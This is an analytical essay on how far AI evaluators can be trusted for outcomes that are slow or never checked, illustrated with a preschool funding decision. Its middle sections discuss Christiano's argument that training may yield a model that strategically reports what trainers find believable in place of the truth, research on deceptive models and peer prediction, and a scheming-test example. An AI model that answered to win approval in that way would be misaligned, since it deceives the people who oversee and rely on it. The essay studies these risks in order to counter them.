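A model trained only on old text could be tested on many more years. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. That cutoff leaves nine separate decades to test it on, but only two separate 36-year periods.

One study measured a language model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The result is suggestive, but surprise at a description isn't a forecast score, and unfamiliar words such as "television" could cause part of the rise.

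The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the language model talkie called a second world war unlikely and described a 2026 with steamships and railroads. But Levine and colleagues found that it could also give some details of that war and of the United Nations, because their filter had missed some text from after 1930. They also used a modern AI model to grade its answers in later training, which shaped its behaviour in ways that don't belong to 1930.

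Old text is also difficult to learn from. A model trained on the output of ordinary scanning software got only 30% of the performance it would have had from texts transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a model with an even earlier cutoff, mentions another model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still writes "Digitized by Google".

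Models with more recent training cutoffs are better but leave fewer years of outcomes to test them on. The models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have up to 4 billion parameters and come close to ordinary models of similar size in language comprehension. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) treat the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound on what can be forecast. That seems reasonable for asking whether something is predictable at all, but it doesn't give a council the track record of the stronger, modern evaluator the council would use. A record of that evaluator over decades will take decades to collect.

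People's long-range forecasts are some guide to what is possible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. So long-range skill exists on some questions, although both subjects change slowly and a forecaster can do well on them by expecting little change.

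### Using early measurements in place of late ones

Instead of waiting for the children's earnings, the council could predict them from something it can measure soon. An early measurement used in this way is called a surrogate. Economists including Susan Athey and Raj Chetty proposed combining several surrogates into one prediction, the surrogate index:

1. Find records of people who took similar tests as children and are now past forty.
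2. Fit a formula that predicts their earnings from the early tests.
3. Run the preschool lottery and test both groups of children after a year.
4. Apply the formula to every child and compare the two groups' average predicted earnings.

Suppose the old records show that each extra point on the vocabulary test is associated with $150 more in yearly earnings, and the programme raises scores by 3 points. The index then predicts an earnings gain of $450 a year.

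This is right only if the programme affects earnings entirely through what the index measures. Suppose the teachers get the 3 points through long drills, which also make some children dislike school, and this dislike lowers average earnings at forty by $700 a year. The true effect is then a loss of $250 a year, and a larger trial would only estimate the wrong figure of $450 more precisely. Adding a measure of how children feel about school would help, but the council can't be sure it has thought of every other way the programme could affect earnings.

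The old relationship must also hold for the new children. Children with rich parents tend to know more words and to earn more later, partly because of their parents' money. A programme that teaches children more words doesn't make their parents richer, so the $150 may be too high from the start.

Early gains can come before later losses. When Tennessee's state preschools had too many applicants, some schools gave out places by lottery. Children who got a place were ahead at the end of the preschool year, but by sixth grade they had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems than the others. Anyone relying on an index built on the first tests would have recommended the programme. In Boston, a similar lottery had no detectable effect on later state tests, yet the children who won places were more likely to go to college, a benefit that an index built on test scores would not have reflected.

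An AI evaluator can use more surrogates than a simple formula can, including teachers' notes and examples of children's work. But it still learns how well they predict later outcomes from children who grew up decades ago, and it gives no weight to anything that nobody recorded then. It therefore inherits a bias toward benefits that produce early evidence.

### Chained prediction

With chained prediction, a model learns to predict its own later judgement. Suppose the evaluator predicts earnings of $40,000 for a four-year-old. A year later, with the child's first school reports, it predicts $43,000. Training can then move the first prediction part of the way toward the second, say by a tenth, to $40,300. The prediction at five learns from the one at six in the same way, and only the last, at thirty-nine, learns from real earnings. In general,

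$$V_t \leftarrow V_t + \alpha\,(V_{t+1} - V_t),$$

where $V_t$ is the prediction at age $t$ and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning.

The developers can observe people of every age from four to thirty-nine for a single year and link the one-year changes, instead of following one group of children for 36 years. Statisticians calculate life expectancy in much the same way, from current death rates at every age. This gives an answer quickly, but it assumes that today's four-year-olds will live through conditions like those that older people face now.

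It also assumes that the record at each age contains everything that matters for the rest of the chain. If dislike of school isn't in the record at five, the prediction at five can't pass it back to the prediction at four. The surrogate index needs the same condition, but here it must hold at every step.

Small errors can also compound. If each of 36 steps overstates earnings by 1%, the first prediction is 43% too high. Comparing neighbouring predictions may not reveal a problem. If an evaluator's earnings predictions for talkative children are $2,000 too high at every age, they are consistent with each other, and only the children's real earnings at the end of the chain can correct them.

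Checking whether an evaluator's predictions are consistent with each other can therefore reveal errors but can't establish accuracy. An evaluator that gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2035 and a 30% chance by 2040 has made a mistake, but one that avoids such contradictions may still be wrong about both probabilities. Chandak and colleagues report that training on short-range questions made their model's long-term forecasts much more consistent. That is an improvement, though it doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate.

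### Ngo and Christiano on longer horizons

In January 2021, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano argued about whether skills learned from quick feedback carry over to slow tasks. Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that developers can't easily train models on results that take years. He expected developers to teach models good reasoning on tasks with quick feedback, and the models to apply it to longer tasks. He argued that a person who moves into a new field can learn its subtle concepts, as well as the parts that are easy to measure, from instructions and a little feedback. He saw no reason why a model with a detailed understanding of the world should have a strong bias toward measurable goals on long tasks.

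Christiano agreed that reasoning might well carry over from, say, 100 days to 10,000. A model could apply a short-range predictor repeatedly, or combine days into weeks and weeks into years. But he worried that these methods would also carry over the short-range goal. A system trained to reduce reported crime over a month might learn to reduce reported crime over a decade. He argued that generalising to longer horizons doesn't imply generalising from what can be measured to what can't. He called the questions about generalisation wide open, and thought researchers would most likely find techniques that work.

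Ngo replied that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years, so a goal this specific probably wouldn't carry over. He thought a general habit of following instructions was more likely to carry over. Christiano answered that "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" fits the same training just as well. The two habits differ only when the rater is wrong, and if the rater never notices the mistake, training doesn't favor following instructions over seeking high ratings.

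Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about how much developers could use slow feedback. Ngo distinguished feedback that is easy enough to collect for training from feedback that only shows whether a finished system is doing its job. He thought slow checks would remain trustworthy because a system that has never trained on them has had no chance to learn to exploit them. Christiano expected developers to use the slow results too, either to choose between systems or to train a model to predict those results. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. If those examples were spread evenly over 20 years, with a correlation of 0.05 within each year, they would provide about as much information as 385 independent examples. That might be enough to choose between a few systems, but it is a small set for training.

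By the end, Ngo said he had more sympathy for the argument, which he had at first misread as about systems that don't understand the world. He still doubted that trial and error over a year or more would shape AI systems much, because it is so slow.

Ngo allowed in passing that prediction might be an exception to his doubts about longer tasks, because it is a natural concept that transfers easily, though he added that this depends on the kind of prediction. His remark matters for evaluators because one asked about earnings at forty is making a prediction. Later work gives his view some support. The models in *FutureWorld* trained only on yes-or-no questions but also improved at multiple-choice and numerical forecasts. However, those forecasts concerned the next few days, so they don't show that the skill carries over to predictions about outcomes decades away.

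Christiano's distinction limits what even a good result would prove. Every question in the forecasting studies eventually had an answer, and a person's earnings at forty can eventually be checked too. If an evaluator trained on 90-day forecasts were accurate over ten years, that would show it can predict such outcomes further ahead, but not that it can recognise a good childhood.

### How much the length of the delay matters

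When outcomes take up to about three months to appear, developers can train an evaluator on thousands of real results, and the circularity objection is nearly as weak as it is for quick checks. The evaluator should still have to beat a constant forecast of 50%, and the market price if there is one, on questions from after its training data ended.

When an outcome takes one or two years to appear, there are still enough past cases to test an evaluator, but good results from a single year could be luck. Good results across several separate years deserve moderate trust. When the outcome takes ten years, real results can still rule out a bad evaluator, but there are hardly enough of them for training. The evaluator's verdict then depends mostly on early measurements used as surrogates for the outcome, and the objection that it is biased toward what can be measured is strong wherever a plan could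 do harm that those measurements miss.

The objection holds almost entirely for earnings at forty. The council should treat the evaluator's figure as one informed guess, and shouldn't let its apparent precision outweigh what the council knows about the programme. Besides holding the lottery, the council can record the forecast now so that its successors can check it once the children are forty.

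## When the outcome is never checked

No procedure settles whether the preschool gave its children a good childhood. Nobody can even confirm whether one four-year-old enjoyed her mornings there, since she may say yes to please her mother. An AI evaluator will answer both questions if the council asks, and it may be right. But it has to rely on skills it learned from questions that somebody did check, and there is a serious argument that the skill that carries over will be producing answers people like.

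### Three models with the same knowledge

Paul Christiano made this argument in 2020, in the post where he also defined accessible information. His own example is about what a woman called Alice is thinking. Suppose instead that developers have thousands of hours of recordings from preschools, and that they train models to answer questions about a girl called Mia. The argument compares three models:

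1. The first reports only facts that somebody can check, such as whether Mia will cry when her father leaves. To predict this well, it probably has to represent something about how she feels. But it has no way to put that into words, so it can't say whether she is happy.
2. The second has the same knowledge and honestly reports what it implies about Mia's feelings, for example that she likes the other children but the noise frightens her.
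3. The third also has the same knowledge. For every question, it works out which answer its trainers will score best, and gives that answer.

The developers want the second model. They can easily rule out the first by requiring plausible, consistent answers about feelings, but the third passes that test too. The trainers can check an answer about whether Mia will cry against the recording, so the true answer scores best. They have only their own impression of whether she is happy, so the answer they find most believable scores best. Believability then fully substitutes for truth, even if the model has no wish to deceive.

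Training could easily produce the third model, because it may be simpler than the second. A trainer's score is a checkable fact, and all three models are good at predicting checkable facts. The third is therefore the first plus a short step that replaces each question with the question of which answer would score best. The second needs a mechanism for translating many intertwined internal quantities into accurate statements about a child's feelings.

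Honesty doesn't earn the second model a better score, either. Suppose the training set has 6,000 questions that the trainers can check and 4,000 about feelings, which they can't. Suppose also that the honest second model and the strategic third model both get all 6,000 right. On 5% of the questions about feelings, the truth sounds wrong to the trainers, so they mark it down. The honest model then wins approval on 9,800 questions and the strategic one on all 10,000. If the trainers never misjudged an answer, the two would tie at 10,000. Better trainers can therefore shrink or remove the strategic model's advantage, but they can't make the honest model score higher.

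### What the argument assumes

The third model needs enough information about its trainers to predict their scores. Christiano accepted that a weak model would predict them badly and might score lower than an honest one. He expected this disadvantage to disappear by the time models reached human-level knowledge.

The argument also assumes that training tends to find simple models and grades answers without looking at how the model produced them, but neither assumption has to be true. Training changes an existing model in small steps, so it may settle on a more complicated model close to the one it started from. Christiano was slightly more hopeful about using these small steps, by having the model from one stage of training help check the model from the next. Developers can also look inside a model, although what they find is difficult to interpret.

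The most doubtful assumption, at least for language models, is that honest translation is harder to add. Christiano's first model has never had to describe feelings. A language model has read many descriptions of them before anybody scores its answers, so it may already have much of the machinery for honest translation. But it has also read a lot about what people like to hear, and it isn't obvious which of the two training would draw on.

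Christiano saw no obvious way around the problem, but he thought there were enough possible approaches to make it worth working on. His argument shows that a high score on unchecked questions is no evidence that evaluators aren't answering strategically, though it doesn't prove that they will.

One commenter objected that even successful transfer might be of little use. If the council can't distinguish the model whose answers match Mia's feelings from the one whose answers only sound believable, it has no reason to trust either, and an honest evaluator's correct answers are wasted. So the skill has to transfer, and somebody needs grounds for believing it did.

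### A proxy that only the true task can validate

Bowkis and colleagues, in a May 2026 paper, identify the second requirement as the main difficulty. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, like proving a theorem, to fuzzy, like deciding what a paper implies. Hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

For such tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest pairing the true task, which is what developers want done, with a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts those results well may have learned what drives honest behaviour, but if the tests don't measure honesty reliably, it may have learned their quirks instead.

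For the preschool, the true task might be to judge whether a programme makes children happy, and the proxy might be to predict how satisfied their parents will say they are. Developers could train an evaluator on thousands of parent surveys, and it might learn a lot about children. It would also learn that parents like long opening hours and tidy drawings, which may not make children any happier.

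To find out which lesson the evaluator applies, the developers would have to score it on the true task, and if they could do that, they would hardly need the proxy. They could compare its verdicts with a second proxy, such as teachers' ratings, but then they would need to know whether teachers' ratings track happiness. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways out of this regress. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or find better ways to evaluate the true task. The first way doesn't entirely escape the problem, because researchers have to test a theory of generalisation on tasks where somebody knows the answers.

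### Why the remaining errors are the hidden ones

Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on approval leaves the errors reviewers miss. Suppose an evaluator's reports contain 100 wrong figures, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 misleading comparisons, of which they catch 10%. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, 10 wrong figures and 90 misleading comparisons remain. The total has halved, from 200 to 100. But at the same catch rates, a new review would find only about 18 errors, compared with 100 in the first, so reviewers would see an 82% drop.

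AI systems can also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent writes a test for covert scheming and saves it as `scheming_test.py`, so the model being tested can tell from the filename what the test is for.

People have held on to unchecked errors too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. They were able to correct the error because they kept producing results that could contradict their theories, which doesn't happen when nobody checks the outcome.

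Some people expect training on more and more checkable tasks to improve performance on fuzzy ones, and they can cite how well models already write. Bowkis and colleagues argue that direct feedback explains this better than transfer does, because people's judgements of writing are reliable enough to train on.

One commenter on the paper thought it exaggerated the danger of overconfidence, arguing that readers will know AI-generated research contains errors and will discount all of it. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones. A council could discount its evaluator's verdicts in the same way. That would protect the council from the worst mistakes, but it would have to guess how much to discount the verdicts and would lose much of the benefit of having an evaluator.

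### Using checkable research to reach the rest

Carlsmith, who is more optimistic, sorts research by how people evaluate it in his 2025 essay on automating alignment research. In "number go up" work, a precise metric shows whether something improved. In normal science, researchers have to interpret results and choose experiments, but they keep correcting their mistakes using data and formal methods. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people form views by thinking and arguing, and they never see the answer. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science but a fairly weak one with conceptual research, because disagreements there last so long.

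He plans to automate the well-evaluated kind first and use it to study how to evaluate the other. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on supervision methods. For instance, developers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them. They could build a simulated civilisation and ask for forecasts of what happens as it keeps running. They could also train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it at difficulty 2, as evidence about difficulty 3, where nobody can check the answers.

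Carlsmith denies that this is circular. He points out that people don't need to know much physics to build an AI system that can do physics, and similarly, they may not need much conceptual research to build one that can do conceptual research.

John Wentworth replied that normal science already depends on conceptual insight, such as spotting the false assumption behind one of the two conflicting reabsorption times. He thought training on empirical results wouldn't produce even a good ordinary scientist unless it happened to teach conceptual skill too. Carlsmith answered that his categories concern how people evaluate a claim, not the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity, for example, required a large conceptual leap, but experiments could test it. This reply answers the point about categories, but not Wentworth's worry about gaps that an AI system fails to report.

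Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought the three categories distracted from the simple difference between progress that is easy to verify and progress that is hard to verify. He said people can judge an idea by gathering new evidence or by weighing its plausibility, elegance and fit with what is already known, and that they differ greatly in how well they do the second. In the sciences, he argued, those who are good at it work out the answer from hints, then collect evidence until everyone else has to agree. He thought philosophy has no such evidence, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them get promoted and hire others like themselves.

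If Byrnes is right, some people probably judge unchecked questions well, but developers can't reliably identify them. Developers can't fix an evaluator just by training it on better judges' approval, because choosing those judges is itself hard to supervise.

A third commenter pointed out a weakness in the plan to reason from difficulties 1 and 2 to difficulty 3. A model that has learned to produce work that looks good to people will pass at the first two levels, where people can recognise good work, but fail at the third. This is Christiano's third model again. Experiments of this kind are still useful for exposing methods that fail at difficulty 2, but a pass doesn't show that a method will work at difficulty 3.

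### From easy problems to hard ones

Researchers have run many such experiments, with mixed results. One 2024 study found that models trained on easy problems did nearly as well on hard problems as models trained on hard ones. Another 2024 study found that this didn't necessarily hold for models that solve problems, but that reward models trained on easy problems could judge harder ones. The finding about reward models is encouraging for AI evaluators, since reward models are a type of evaluator.

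Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that the results conflicted partly because people had decided which problems were hard. They estimated difficulty from the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. Their formula gives the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $\beta$:

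$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A model with an ability of 1 solves a problem of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and one of difficulty 3 about 12%. Kordi and colleagues found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then sorted each benchmark's problems into ten equal groups. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training mostly helped with problems of similar difficulty. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, split into ten groups by difficulty, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring groups and much worse from the sixth upward. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, models sometimes did worse than with no training. The difficulty ratings also had little to do with what people find hard, as measured by school grade, for example. A person may therefore misjudge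 how much an unchecked question differs in difficulty from the questions an evaluator trained on.

The training method affects how well a model generalises from easier problems to harder ones. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training Qwen models on 802 simpler problems improved their results on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning worked best. Yet *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on easier problems did not generalise to harder ones, while those trained on the hardest problems could also solve the easy ones.

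The representations paper also found that transfer was close to zero or even negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form. Training on code, for example, didn't carry over to other representations. This finding matters more for unchecked outcomes than the first, because whether Mia is happy is a different kind of question from whether she will cry, not just a harder one. We can therefore infer little about it from success at going from three-step problems to five-step ones.

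### From weak supervisors to strong models

Another set of experiments imitates a situation in which the people training a model know less than it does. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained a model of about GPT-4's level on labels from one at GPT-2's level. The strong model did better than its supervisor, although training had only asked it to reproduce the supervisor's labels. A common measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

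$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its theoretical model, weak supervision draws out features that the strong model learned before this training, and leaves its knowledge of other tasks intact. The weak labels only have to indicate which concept the trainers mean, not teach it. If a language model already has a good idea of what a happy child is like, a teacher's imperfect labels might be enough to make it use that idea. The theory gives no reason to expect the labels to supply the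 idea if the model lacks it.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which the student's advantage over its supervisor eventually collapsed as the number of labelled examples grew, even when the student was much larger. A plausible explanation is that the student can learn roughly what its supervisor intends from a few labels, but also learns the supervisor's exact mistakes when given a great many. That would fit Christiano's worry, because a model that reproduces its supervisor's mistakes scores better than one that doesn't.

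*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that student models trained on labels from weak supervisors still perform worse than models trained on true labels. Label errors do much more damage when the new cases differ from the training cases. Cases whose outcomes nobody could check always differ in at least that respect. Confidently wrong labels can stop the student from learning at all. The paper proposes using a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to decide which labels to trust.

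In all these experiments, researchers needed the right answers to the hard problems to report that transfer succeeded, and better design can't remove that limit. They also needed a model trained on true labels to calculate the share of the gap recovered. The experiments therefore study tasks that researchers treat as unchecked during training and check afterwards. Kordi and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to areas where reliable answers are hard to get. The experiments can reveal general patterns, such as weaker transfer over larger gaps, but somebody still has to judge whether Mia's happiness follows those patterns.

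### Looking for consistency

If there is no answer key, developers can still ask whether a model's answers fit together. One method, contrast-consistent search, takes each claim twice, once with "yes" after it and once with "no". A probe, which is a small formula that reads the model's activations, gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training then adjusts the probe to make

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

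as small as possible over many claims. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. With 0.95 and 0.05, the total is 0.0025. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.25. Nobody has to say which claims are true.

Many properties besides truth split claims in two, such as whether a politician's statement is conservative. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using statements that fact-checkers had rated. Their methods included consistency checks and probes trained on easier questions. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead, because this was the more prominent feature in the model. No one had rewarded the models for this, so substitution can occur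 even without an incentive to please trainers.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and scores near the middle to the politics. None did so reliably, and they often gave overconfident scores to the political claims. Combining several methods helped only partly. Even the methods that use no labels relied partly on the answer key, because a probe can separate two groups of claims without showing which group is true. The researchers used the key to choose whichever direction scored better. Someone with a real unchecked question would need another way to choose the direction.

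*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. To show the method's limits, the researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method picked this reader's favourite no more often than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. In the same paper, people's labels on a gender-prediction task were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

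### Scoring models by how well they predict one another

Peer prediction goes further by trying to make honesty the best strategy. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it from economics to language models. Suppose several evaluators watch recordings of Mia and each describes how she feels.

1. A separate model, the expert, estimates the chance that the second evaluator will give the description it gave. It says 20%.
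2. The expert reads the first evaluator's description and revises its estimate to 50%.
3. The first evaluator earns the logarithm of the second estimate minus the logarithm of the first, which is $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.2 \approx 0.92$.
4. The procedure repeats for every pair of evaluators and every expert.

An empty answer leaves the estimate at 20% and scores zero, while a misleading one that lowers it to 10% scores −0.69. The idea is that a well-informed, honest answer contains information about the world, and so helps to predict what other observers of the same world will say. Under a classic theorem, if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, no one gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable set of strategies gives higher scores. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for a large, varied group whose beliefs differ.

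In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive recovered most of its lost truthfulness after retraining with scores from an expert with only 135 million parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

Peer prediction comes closest to an answer to Christiano's third model, but its guarantee is limited. It covers only honesty, which here means that a model reports its own answer, and that answer can be wrong. If all the evaluators believe that quiet children are content, each one's mistake helps to predict the others'. The theorem also assumes that each model has a single private answer, which it either reports or distorts. Real evaluators share other knowledge, including what parents like to hear. If they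 all reported what parents like to hear, they would predict one another very well, possibly better than if they were honest. To show that the retrained model had become more truthful, Qiu and colleagues still had to compare its answers with known ones.

### Looking inside the model

Christiano's second and third models can give the same answers, but they compute them differently. If developers could see whether an evaluator worked out how Mia feels or what her parents would believe, they would have evidence that no score can provide. Carlsmith thinks a very large amount of research on models' internals might plausibly help quite a lot, though he isn't sure.

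But what a probe can distinguish depends on the examples it is trained on. If developers use 1,000 claims that everybody knows to be true or false, a probe for "true" and a probe for "people believe this" would fit them equally well. Developers also need claims where truth and popular belief differ, such as common misconceptions, and somebody has to know that these are misconceptions. The best available source is questions that specialists can settle but most people get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks of this kind for research on supervision.

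If a probe separates truth from popular belief in medicine and engineering, that is some evidence that the model represents the difference. The developers then have to assume that the model represents truth about a child's feelings in the same way. This is another assumption about transfer, but a more specific one than trusting the evaluator's answers.

### Are human judges any better?

Defenders of AI evaluators can reply that people learn from checkable feedback too. A teacher with thirty years' experience has never checked a child's happiness in a way that would satisfy a sceptic. If the lack of such a check disqualifies an AI evaluator, it seems to disqualify the teacher as well.

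The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for exposing errors in expert judgement, and Gary Klein, known for documenting its successes, published a joint paper in 2009 setting out where they agreed about expert intuition. They concluded that it deserves trust when the situation is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while long-range political forecasters meet neither. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure whether or not these conditions hold.

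The teacher meets the conditions for some judgements. She learns within minutes whether she has calmed a crying child, and she has done it thousands of times. But she gets no such feedback on whether the child will look back on preschool with pleasure, so by this standard her intuition about that deserves little more trust than the evaluator's. The reply is therefore right that the circularity objection isn't an automatic reason to prefer human judges.

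The teacher differs somewhat from the evaluator, though, because nobody has adjusted her tens of thousands of times toward whatever answer scored best. She has therefore had less opportunity to learn to sound right without being right. She was also once a child, which gives her some evidence about children's feelings that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Carlsmith adds that people often have good reason to believe a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and that similar evidence may be harder to get about an AI system.

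The evaluator is much easier to test than a teacher, who would soon notice being asked about the same scene repeatedly. Developers can give the evaluator a thousand versions of the scene, changing only the parents' evident hopes, and see whether its verdict on the child changes.

### Hidden facts and questions of value

"Never checked" covers two situations that call for different amounts of trust. How Mia feels at preschool is an example of the first, a hidden fact. Nobody can observe her feelings directly, but they help explain many things people can observe, such as how she sleeps and whether she runs to the gate in the morning. Scientists similarly infer the existence of electrons from the behaviour of larger objects.

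Such a shared explanation makes transfer more plausible. Suppose the evaluator's answer is that the noise frightens Mia. If so, she should be more relaxed in a quiet room, and the staff can try that tomorrow. If she isn't, that counts against the explanation. Each additional consequence that somebody checks makes it harder for a model to succeed by reporting only what sounds believable, because its answer must also fit what the checks show. The most believable answer therefore gradually gets closer to the true one. Some doubt always remains, because different feelings can produce the same behaviour. For example, a contented, shy child and a frightened one may both sit quietly in a corner.

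Suppose the council has to choose between two preschools. One is calm, safe and a little dull. The other lets children climb trees, so they have more fun but break their arms more often. Even someone who knew every fact about both, including how every child felt, might not know which one gives children the better childhood. An experiment like the quiet room wouldn't help, because no observation would surprise someone who prefers the first preschool and fit the view of someone who prefers the second.

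The circularity objection is strongest here. Nothing outside the training signal favors one answer, so the evaluator's verdict reflects the tastes of the people who wrote its training texts and those who scored its answers. The council may not share those tastes, just as a language model doesn't share the made-up reader's fondness for the sun. Neither more intelligence nor better transfer helps, because people don't agree on what correct transfer would be.

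An evaluator can still predict how many parents would prefer each preschool, and a survey can check the prediction. It can also set out the arguments on each side. Carlsmith notes that philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a good argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the conclusion, so developers could to some extent test how well an evaluator argues each side. The council should ask for the predictions and the arguments, then decide for itself how many broken arms to accept in exchange for having the trees.

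## Combining checked and unchecked parts into one verdict

Most outcomes that matter don't fall into one class. A preschool programme affects vocabulary scores, earnings decades later and how children feel in the morning, but the council votes on the programme as a whole. An evaluator that gives the programme one overall score can therefore mislead the council just by weighting the parts badly.

Christiano describes an extreme case, a company run entirely by A/B tests. An A/B test shows one version of a page to some customers and another to the rest, and the company keeps whichever does better on a metric such as sales. He expects such a company to use up everything its tests don't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, its research would stall, it would be unable to hire, and it would get into trouble with regulators. Every test could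 still be correct. A more insistent pop-up may really increase this week's sales, while the loss of goodwill is too small to notice until the company has added fifty such pop-ups.

One commenter thought part of this problem was fairly easy, because a resource is roughly whatever lets the company pursue many different goals, and one could try to score that ability. The commenter conceded that nobody can observe the ability directly, and Christiano added that the score would leave out other things that matter, such as safety.

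### A model with two parts

A small model shows how much the weights matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the company has 100 proposed changes to its website and adopts the one its evaluator scores highest. Each change has a checkable effect $C$ on this week's sales and an unchecked effect $U$ on goodwill, and its true value is $C+U$. Across the proposals, both effects follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is $r$. The evaluator scores each change as

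$$S = C + kU.$$

With $k=1$ it weights both parts correctly, and with $k=0$ it ignores goodwill. Anything between is misweighting.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If $m$ stands for this number, the change that the company adopts has average effects of

$$C:\ \frac{m(1+kr)}{\sqrt{1+k^2+2kr}}, \qquad U:\ \frac{m(k+r)}{\sqrt{1+k^2+2kr}}.$$

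Let $r=-0.3$, so changes that help sales tend to hurt goodwill somewhat. The table compares three evaluators. Its last two columns show the results when the company chooses from 10,000 proposals, for which $m$ is about 3.85.

| Weight on goodwill | $C$, best of 100 | $U$, best of 100 | Total, best of 100 | $U$, best of 10,000 | Total, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 2.51 | −0.75 | 1.76 | −1.16 | 2.70 |
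| $k=0.5$ | 2.19 | 0.51 | 2.70 | 0.79 | 4.15 |
| $k=1$ | 1.48 | 1.48 | 2.97 | 2.28 | 4.56 |

Goodwill falls only when $k$ is smaller than $-r$, here 0.3. The unchecked part therefore gets worse only if it has a low weight and trades off against the checked part. If $r$ were +0.3, even an evaluator that ignored goodwill would raise it by 0.75, because changes that help sales would tend to help goodwill too. The company can't learn $r$ from its A/B tests, so it would have to measure goodwill, at least on a sample.

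Raising $k$ from 0 to 0.5 closes almost four-fifths of the gap to a perfect evaluator, because an evaluator that gives goodwill half its proper weight already rejects most of the changes that help sales but badly damage goodwill. This is probably the best argument that an evaluator can be useful even if it still has some of the bias.

A low weight can even be right. Suppose the evaluator's estimate of goodwill contains random error as large as the real variation in goodwill. If the evaluator gives this estimate full weight, its top choice out of 100 has an average total value of 2.27, compared with 2.40 at half weight. So when the company sets each weight, it has to consider how accurately the evaluator judges that part as well as how much it thinks the part is worth.

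### When more options make things worse

In this model, the total keeps rising as the number of options grows, even at $k=0$. Choosing from 10,000 proposals on sales alone gives a total of 2.70 and lowers goodwill by 1.16. Choosing from 100 proposals with half weight on goodwill gives the same total but raises goodwill by 0.51.

The total rises only because goodwill loses 0.3 for every 1 that sales gain, and the two count equally. If goodwill counts five times as much as sales, the best of 100 at $k=0$ has a value of $2.51 - 5 \times 0.75$, or about −1.25. The best of 10,000 is worse, at about −1.9, and in either case the company would do better to pick a proposal at random. With this correlation, the gains and losses cancel when the unchecked part counts about 3.3 times as much as the checked one.

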